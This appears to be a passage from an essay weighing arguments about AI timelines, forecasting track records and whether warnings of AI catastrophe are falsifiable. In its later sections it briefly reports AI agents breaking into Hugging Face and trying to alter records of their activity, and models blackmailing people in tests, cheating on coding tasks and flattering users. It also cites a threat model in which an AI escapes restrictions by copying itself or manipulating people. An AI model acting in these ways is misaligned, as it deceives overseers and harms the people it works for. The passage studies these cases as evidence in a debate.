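The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people remaining in control, and see no reason to expect a sudden break.

They separate several steps that charts of capability combine. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Electric power is the classic example. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but the large gains in factory productivity came about 40 years later. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little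 by itself. Owners also had to redesign whole factories around the flow of production and train workers and managers for them.

Change is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but when outside researchers evaluated it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. After experiences like that, regulators and hospitals have good reason to move slowly, even when benchmark scores rise.

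"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes how many people use AI from how much they use it. It cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Benchmarks make the gap easy to overlook, because a model can pass the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job.

Their strongest argument concerns AI development itself. If an AI can learn some jobs only by doing them, developers need access to real workplaces, and organisations will give an unproven system access slowly and in stages. Companies improved self-driving cars this way, gradually expanding where and in what conditions the cars could operate. Slow adoption would then delay the capabilities as well as their effects. This fits Epoch's and METR's tests, in which models did better on clearly defined tasks than on work that calls for judgment.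 Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. The two sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were developed and deployed in the near future. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect today's kind of AI to change the economy gradually, but it doesn't show that strong AGI is far away. To show that, Narayanan and Kapoor need their further claim that AI has to learn from slow experience in the world.

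The claim is weakest inside the AI companies, which don't have to wait for hospitals or factories. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. The same company builds the agents, uses them and learns from their mistakes, so it avoids most of the usual obstacles to adoption. If AI research alone can produce much more capable systems, slow adoption elsewhere won't prevent it. Some harms don't depend on adoption either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had used them.

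Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. They say the second milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The 69-year gap is therefore better evidence that researchers answer differently worded questions inconsistently than that adoption takes 69 years.

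### How good is the record on obstacles?

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to people who name something that AI can't do. They admit that important obstacles may remain, but say the field is "good at overcoming obstacles" and expect researchers to overcome these as they did earlier ones. For decades, computers struggled to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a car. Then they couldn't play Go well, and as late as 2019 they had trouble writing coherently. Far more people now work on AI than in 2012, and the major conferences are nine or ten times as large.

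This is an induction, an inference from past cases to the next one, and a simple rule gives a rough idea of its strength. Suppose researchers have overcome all of the last *n* obstacles, and nothing else is known about their chances. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the probability that they will also overcome all of the next *m*:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After three successes, the chance of overcoming the next obstacle is 80%, but the chance of overcoming all of the next ten is only 29%. After 20 successes, those figures rise to 95% and 68%. The inference from past successes is therefore fairly strong if one obstacle remains and much weaker if many do, but nobody knows how many remain.

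The rule also depends on a fair record, and a list of famous successes isn't one. A fair test would list the obstacles that experts named in, say, 2015 and check all of them, including those that still stand. Yudkowsky and Soares provide one case that can be checked this way. In July 2025 they named long-term memory and consistent planning as weaknesses and expected developers to make progress on both. METR's tasks are single pieces of work that people can't easily split into independent parts, and the best horizon on them rose from about two hours in August 2025 to at least 16 hours in April 2026. The prediction has held up well so far, at least for software.

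A sceptic could reply that success was easy to measure for the earlier obstacles. Image recognition came with millions of labelled photographs, and every game of Go has a winner. There is no such score for choosing a good research question, and the result may take years to appear. This is a good reason to expect slower progress on judgment than on mathematics. But conversation has no clear score either, and developers made chatbots good at it by training them on huge amounts of text and ratings from people.

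Recent reports from OpenAI suggest that this obstacle may also be starting to shrink. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers still complain about their agents' judgment, and when the company asked them about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. These employees were describing their own company's products, so their statements carry less weight than METR's finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful.

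The record of past progress is weak evidence about timing, however strong it is otherwise. Computers took decades to learn to recognise cats, but only a few years to go from barely coherent text to fluent conversation. The next obstacle could take years or decades. Extrapolating from the record therefore supports alarm without a date much better than it supports predictions of superintelligence in 2027.

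### Delay or dead end

Some of these objections, if correct, would only delay transformative AI. Examples are a pause between two techniques, a constant gap between benchmarks and real work, and slow adoption, which would delay the transformation of the economy. Others concern whether transformative AI will arrive at all, at least by the current route. These include a permanent ceiling and expertise that AI could learn only from data nobody can collect. The first-step fallacy also belongs in this group, although it allows for another route.

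The two kinds of objection affect the case for early preparation very differently. If dangerous AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, a government that waits three years to start on a five-year safety measure loses 11% of the benefit. If benchmarks have exaggerated progress by five doublings, so that the danger can't begin for another 20 months, the loss from waiting rises slightly to 12%, because the measure is now more likely to be ready in time if the government starts at once.

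Narayanan and Kapoor expect change from AI to take decades. Their forecast helps the sceptic's case only if people can rely on it, and a government would have to be nearly certain it was right before planning around it.

Someone who sees a 50% chance that the path never leads to transformative AI should halve their estimate of the loss, to about 5%, and someone who sees a 90% chance should put it at about 1%. If the danger is human extinction, even 1% of an effective measure's benefit could justify a cheap precaution, but it would rarely justify an expensive one. Critics therefore weaken the argument from trend more by showing that a dead end is likely than by showing that the forecasts are a few years too early.

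## How have past readings of the trend turned out?

Enough forecasts about AI have now come due to show that most forecasters in the past few years underestimated its progress. The leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and so did the best-known scenario of rapid progress, though that scenario was more accurate than most forecasts.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability each group assigned to the AI outcomes that later occurred.

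| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four questions are closer to one test than to four, because anyone who underrated language models in 2022 would have missed on all of them. If they were separate tests, the experts' combined probability would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither group underrated technology in general, since both expected hydrogen made with renewable energy to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did.

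Neither individual forecasters in the tournament nor the median of all their forecasts beat a rule that simply extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The result still modestly supports extrapolating trends over two or three years.

Surveys of AI researchers have also moved toward earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues note that the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in the 2023 survey. They leave open whether the researchers had learned something or were following a habit, dating from the mid-twentieth century, of placing such machines 15 to 25 years away. The timing suggests they had learned something. If researchers always placed the date 20 years away, it would get a year later every year, but according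 to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median became 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, with ChatGPT released in between. In 2022 the researchers had expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

Researchers have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a reviewer checked predictions for 32 milestones from a survey of 352 experts, six years after they had answered, and judged them "just right" overall.

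### Where Metaculus stands now

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the falling Metaculus estimates as a case of forecasters being surprised "again and again", but their series stops in 2023. The table extends it with later figures from Metaculus and 80,000 Hours. The estimates come from Barnett's (2020) question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which has drawn about 1,800 forecasters.

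| Date of forecast | Median date for general AI | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2049 | 28 years |
| 2022 | 2037 | 15 years |
| 2023 | 2033 | 10 years |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 years |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 years |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 years |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | 4 years |

The median forecast moved 16 years earlier between 2021 and 2023, and has since moved back and forth within a range of about three and a half years. When a year passes without the event, the median should move later, because forecasters can no longer assign any probability to that year. With a constant hazard rate, it would move a full year later. Forecasters who said 2033 in 2023 and still said 2033 in early 2026 must therefore have seen some evidence of faster progress.

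The question is an imperfect guide to transformative AI. 80,000 Hours points out that its definition requires general robotic skills, which lag behind, but doesn't require an AI to work independently for long periods or have new scientific insights. An AI could therefore transform office work without meeting the definition. It's also possible that an AI that met the definition would still be unable to do most remote jobs.

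### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

In a later round, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured at the time was 1.5 hours. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already announced the model in April, so much of the progress the panel expected over eight months had happened before some members answered.

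The median expert also expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, which is less than ten months even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. Their forecasts therefore imply that the trend is about to slow sharply.

The panel is much more conservative about AGI than Metaculus. The definition is demanding, requiring an AI to outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if that happens, a median year of 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' overall median to the late 2050s.

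Questions about what other panelists will agree on are easy to misread. The institute revised its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after a reader known as titotal showed that the post misdescribed a forecast of this kind.

### Todd's scorecard

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He reviewed his March 2025 article, which argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and the formal forecasts he made after joining LEAP that August. He judged that about three of the article's figures for the end of 2026 were on track and three or four were too slow. The table shows his later forecasts.

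| Quantity | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
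| Leading AI companies' annualised revenue | $225 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| AI solves a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 7% chance by December 2027 | apparently solved in September 2026, but not yet formally validated |

Todd judges that the time horizon, the share of work and the revenue fell within the ranges he forecast, though he thinks the revenue figure may prove too high. In his other forecasts, he expected much slower progress than occurred. Other researchers also underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of that kind was about 2054.

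This is one person grading his own work over a period when progress happened to speed up, so it can't show that he or anyone else will underestimate progress over the next 18 months. His explanations of the errors are more useful than the score. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued.

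He also misread percentages. On a benchmark that follows an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer. On FrontierMath, for example, the best score was 2% in late 2024 and about 41% a year later. If the logarithm of the odds had kept rising at the same rate, the score would have reached 91% by the end of September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But the projection would have been only 55% if it had started from the 24% that OpenAI's o3 model scored in December 2024.

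### Forecasts that were too fast

Todd found that AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. In January 2025 the leaders generally expected AGI within two to five years, and multiplying those times by the same one to three gives a range from 2027 to 2040.

Company leaders' most quoted predictions look worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 entries by September 2026 and counted only the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal as a hit. The misses include forecasts by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, by Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site chooses the most prominent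 predictions, so its one-in-five hit rate isn't a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right. Some of the misses were premature rather than baseless, since AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories.

The most detailed fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research, and progresses to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) converted each measurable prediction into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, so a development due in 20 months would take about 31.

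That number depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave between 0.58 and 0.66, while taking every prediction separately gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Progress on the time horizon alone scored 0.66, well behind schedule, against the curve published with the scenario. But that curve contained an error, and progress scored 1.04, on schedule, against the trajectory the model should have produced.

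The scenario's largest benchmark error was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. As more data arrived, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 0.75 times the scenario's in July 2026, and by August the project put it at 0.7 to 0.9.

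Events have lagged the AI 2027 scenario by roughly as much as most of its team expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said at the time that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year and that his median had already moved to 2028. Other team members had later medians, and the post suggested reading the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed. When the project published new medians, several newspapers compared them with the old most likely year, which exaggerated the change, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

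### Three revisions in one year

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. Until the autumn, its main milestone was the Automated Coder, its term for an AI that automates coding.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

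*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives two main reasons for the change in April. New models had kept to the faster trend on METR's chart, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

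In August, Lifland and colleagues added a method that doesn't use time horizons. It starts from the uplift that AI gives to software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift and U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and the doubling time at five months. That means 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

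The forecast date is very sensitive to today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. The estimate of 4 from Anthropic's staff survey would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would push it back to spring 2030. He nevertheless became slightly more confident in August, because methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the results, but he chose them all himself, from one view of AI progress, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

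METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR was right, AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. In February they had listed AI's contribution to software research among the things running behind *AI 2027*, but on the new figure it was five months ahead.

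They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also estimate a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

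### What the surprise means

Events given an accurate 4% probability happen about once in every 25 such forecasts, so one surprise doesn't prove a model wrong, but it should reduce confidence in it. Suppose someone was 75% confident in the model and 25% confident in a rival view that gave a speed-up of 1.7 a 30% chance. Their confidence in the model would then fall to about 29% under Bayes' rule.

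That assumes the speed-up is real. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3, and Tadepalli thinks extra compute for experiments explains much of the acceleration. So the surprise may come from an error in the measurement. The AI Futures Project looked for a fault in its model but reached no strong conclusion.

Some of the new dates also come from the model that had just failed. Lifland and colleagues ran it with many different settings, kept only the runs that matched METR's November estimate, and took their median date, February 2027. These runs come from the extreme end of the original forecast. They may match the estimate for the wrong reasons, in which case they are a poor guide to what happens next. When the team also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

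Simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One extended the recent rise in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing which experiments to run. Another extended the trend in the share of Anthropic's work that AI does. These methods work without the full model, but they depend on the latest measurements, and several rely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

The model's forecast was too low, as most forecasts were, but forecasters have also had to move their dates later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a chart of public forecasts on LessWrong, shows people moving their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Someone who could predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. The record is therefore a good reason to allow for more surprises in both directions, but less reason to expect that the next surprise will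 be faster progress.

### Benchmarks, revenue and effects on the world

Forecasters' accuracy depends heavily on what they forecast. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked the public to predict 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened.

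| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, expert level = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

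These respondents forecast benchmark scores well, and predicted the FrontierMath score a year ahead almost exactly. But eight months later Todd, who was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. Benchmark scores are therefore somewhat predictable, but mainly by people who already took the trend seriously.

Almost everyone underestimated revenue, including people with short timelines. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Part of the error in the AI Digest forecast came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that correcting it would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion.

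Some forecasts of AI's wider effects were too high and others too low. AI Digest respondents expected far more public concern than there was, and the AI Futures Project calls its prediction about the public salience of AI its biggest error. But the AI Digest respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

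Kokotajlo's record over five years shows the same divide. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, AI agents, and enough revenue to repay training runs costing more than $100 million. The essay also predicted a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, which did not happen. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Nardo argues that politics now matters more to how AI turns out, and that nobody can forecast politics by extending a line on a chart.

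The argument from trend relies on all of these kinds of forecast. The record supports it well on whether AI will keep improving at measurable tasks, but much less on how governments will respond or how soon the economy will change.

### From short-range accuracy to a new milestone

Even an excellent record of predicting benchmark scores is weak evidence that a forecaster is right about when transformative AI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Lifland and Erdil can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they interpret those scores differently. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no significant correlation between accuracy on its tournament's settled questions and beliefs about the long-term risk of extinction.

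Kokotajlo's April revision shows why data can settle only part of the disagreement. At the time, the best 80% horizon was about one hour. Reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at his old doubling time of 5.5 months. With his new target of one working year and a doubling time of four months, it takes 44 months. His own median was sooner because his model lets the trend accelerate. About 19 of the 25 months saved come from the shorter doubling time, which METR can check against new models. The other six come from lowering the target, which nobody can check until an Automated Coder exists. Lifland and colleagues admitted in August that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

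Small errors also grow in longer forecasts. If the doubling time turns out to be five months instead of four, a forecast three doublings ahead is off by three months, but one 11 doublings ahead is off by 11 months.

Most forecasters don't allow for errors like these. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was how high an AI would rank in a programming contest by 2027. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever the result. He found the same overconfidence on every question.

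### What unstable dates mean for people who give none

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the changing estimates as evidence that nobody knows when dangerous AI will come. The record supports them on exact dates. The Metaculus median moved 12 years earlier between 2021 and 2022. Kokotajlo, a professional AI forecaster, moved his date for automated coding by about two years in eight months.

The instability of these forecasts matters less for deciding whether to prepare than for estimating a date. If AGI's hazard rate is constant, Metaculus's 2021 median wait of 28 years implies a rate of about 2.5% a year, and its July 2026 median of a little over four years implies about 16%. If a safety measure takes five years to complete, starting three years late would lose 6% of its benefit at the lower rate and 17% at the higher. LEAP's experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at roughly 20%, which implies a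 loss of about 5%. Forecasts that differ by decades therefore all give some reason to start preparing.

They would still disagree about what to start on. Kokotajlo's January median of late 2029 implies a hazard rate of about 18% a year, while a median one year away, close to the project's forecast in November, implies about 69%. The two forecasts are for different milestones, but someone who treated each milestone as the arrival of danger would make very different plans. If a measure takes five years, starting it three years late would lose 17% of its benefit at the January rate and only 3% at the November rate. If it takes one year, the same delay would lose 35% at the January rate and 44% at the November rate.

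People who decline to name a date avoid errors of this size, but they still have to decide how much weight to give very short timelines, because that determines which measures should come first.

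## Can the argument be proved wrong?

Critics say that a warning about AI is empty if it names no date, because no date can arrive and prove it wrong. If 2030 passes without transformative AI, the people who gave the warning can say it is still coming, and they can say so again in 2040. News about AI doesn't seem to count against them either, and if they would give the same warning whatever happened, then what happened can't be their evidence for it. They can take fast progress as a sign that the danger is close, and slow progress as a lull before the next technique. They can cite a model that breaks out of a test as an example of the danger, and say that a model that behaves well is too weak to do harm or has learned to hide its aims.

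### What Popper asked for

The philosopher Karl Popper gave this complaint its usual form in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). He called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it and so give reason to abandon it. Albert Einstein's theory of gravity met this standard because it predicted how much the Sun bends passing starlight, and astronomers at the eclipse of 1919 could have measured a different amount.

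Popper thought that the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority, was not falsifiable. He imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime while the second needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper concluded that a theory able to explain every case gets no support from any of them. He used falsifiability to separate science from other kinds of claim, and did not think that every unfalsifiable claim was false or meaningless.

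Claims that something will happen "eventually" cannot be proved wrong because they set no deadline. They resemble the claim that a white raven exists, which a single sighting would prove but nobody can refute, because the bird might live where nobody has looked. Likewise, if transformative AI has not arrived by a given year, it might still arrive later. No observation could contradict either half of the AI Futures Project's view that AGI and superintelligence "will eventually be built and might be built soon".

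Statements of probability cause a different problem, because they never completely rule out a long run of quiet years. Popper proposed that scientists agree to treat very improbable results as ruled out. Suppose they reject any claim that gave less than a 5% chance to what actually happened. With a constant hazard rate of *h* a year, the chance of T quiet years is e^(−hT), which falls below 5% once T passes about 3/h. That takes 15 years at a rate of 20%, 60 years at 5% and 150 years at 2%. Christiano's one-in-three chance within a year, if it stayed the same every year, would be rejected after a little over seven quiet years.

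The boldest forecasts are therefore the easiest to refute. The argument from trend needs only a modest hazard rate, so waiting alone can't refute it soon enough to help anyone decide what to do, and critics have to test its premises instead.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, direct the charge of unfalsifiability at Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by saying that their critics think its work will destroy the world. They object to the claim that AIs trained by today's methods will end up with alien preferences and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone in pursuit of them. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, but they want a theory of training that also makes predictions about existing systems. If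 the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligences, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence in their online supplement, including cases of models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users and drove some of them to delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human failings, not alien ones. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone.

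Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour in AI models, because developers trained the models until they behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, an idea nobody takes seriously without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have long experience with coworkers who bring food but no experience with superintelligence. But it shows that friendly behaviour can't support the alien-preferences theory if the theory allows for both friendly and unfriendly behaviour.

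Barnett and colleagues' two complaints, that the theory can't be tested and that the evidence so far counts against it, also conflict. They say the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting today. If so, it can be tested. The complaints are consistent only if Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted the theory after it failed, as Barnett and colleagues suspect. However, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't clearly predict such plots now, because they expect the real danger only once an AI is strong enough to win.

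The rival theory, that AIs pick up human drives from human writing, is no easier to refute. People have lied, stolen, murdered and conquered, so almost anything an AI does will resemble something a person has done. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their activity, one side could attribute this to alien drives and the other to ordinary cheating. The incident is worrying under both theories, but it doesn't show which is right. One reader of a forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay called the dispute a red herring, because a superintelligence with one person's selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

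In an earlier online exchange, Barnett had similarly complained that MIRI's researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe. He rejected Yudkowsky's reply that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. Endpoints are sometimes easier to predict. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour. Physicists know this because they have watched enormous numbers of atoms decay, but nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence. A good theory of the endpoint can usually also be used to predict part of the path, just as an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth can calculate where it will be next week.

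In the same exchange, Barnett told Kokotajlo that he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had published detailed predictions for the next several years. So even Barnett faults how some people argue for alarm, rather than alarm itself.

### Which premises can be tested?

The charge of unfalsifiability hardly applies to claims about growth rates. In their essay, Barnett and colleagues don't dispute that AI is improving quickly, and Erdil's own median date for full automation is 2040. Claims about trends are also publicly proved wrong fairly often.

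In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that very fast progress that year might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes, and he concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than its historical rate, but not much faster. A reader replying to tdo thought GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose steepest curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. The reader was right about the curve, since the best 80% horizon was still only about one hour in February 2026.

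Lifland and Kokotajlo say they filled *AI 2027* with "concrete, falsifiable predictions". They later attributed a missed prediction to an error in the published curve. Popper distrusted repairs made after a prediction fails, but this repair is easier to defend than most because it brought the curve into line with the model instead of adding a new assumption.

The premise that nothing blocks the path to transformative AI is harder to test. One proven barrier would refute it, but a barrier looks at first like a pause between two techniques. People who hold the premise could say in advance how long a plateau would have to last before they changed their minds. One reasonable standard would be no rise in capability while training compute grows tenfold, which takes about two and a half years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

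The premise about catastrophe is the hardest to test, because by the time it was fully confirmed, it would be too late to prevent the catastrophe. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) study one version of it, the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They call this the "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They point out that nobody should test it by experiment unless they already know it is false, and that even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to any risk that exists.

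They therefore ask what a theoretical model would need in order to test the usual arguments for the hypothesis. They compare this to a dispute about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon can't settle that dispute, however precise it is. Similarly, a model of AI risk can't just give the AI two buttons marked "help" and "harm". Human concerns have to arise from more basic parts of the simulated world, and the AI has to be able to dismantle almost anything in that world. Some outcomes have to represent extinction. The model also needs at least one way for the AI to get around restrictions, such as copying itself or manipulating others who react to its actions.

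A rigorous answer would also require experts to find the AI's best strategies and prove that they are close to optimal. They can do this for some versions of poker, but not for the real world. Each requirement makes the model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that the risk may be "invisible to current scientific methods" whether or not it is real. This supports neither side, because those methods could not distinguish a real danger from a nonexistent one.

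Acting on a warning can also make it hard to tell whether the warning was right. In their November forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, but they also call for a pause. If governments agreed to one and superintelligence did not arrive in 2027, the pause might have worked, or superintelligence might never have been close. People still argue about whether the year 2000 computer bug did little damage because companies and governments had spent heavily on fixing it or because it was never a serious threat.

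### Do the critics pass their own test?

In his exchange with Barnett, Kokotajlo replied that falsifiability is a relation between rival theories. If MIRI and its critics both expect increasingly capable and mostly helpful AI until the point where people either lose control or keep it, nothing before that point can refute either side. It is then a mistake to call only one of them unfalsifiable. Critics can still reject MIRI's view, but they need another reason.

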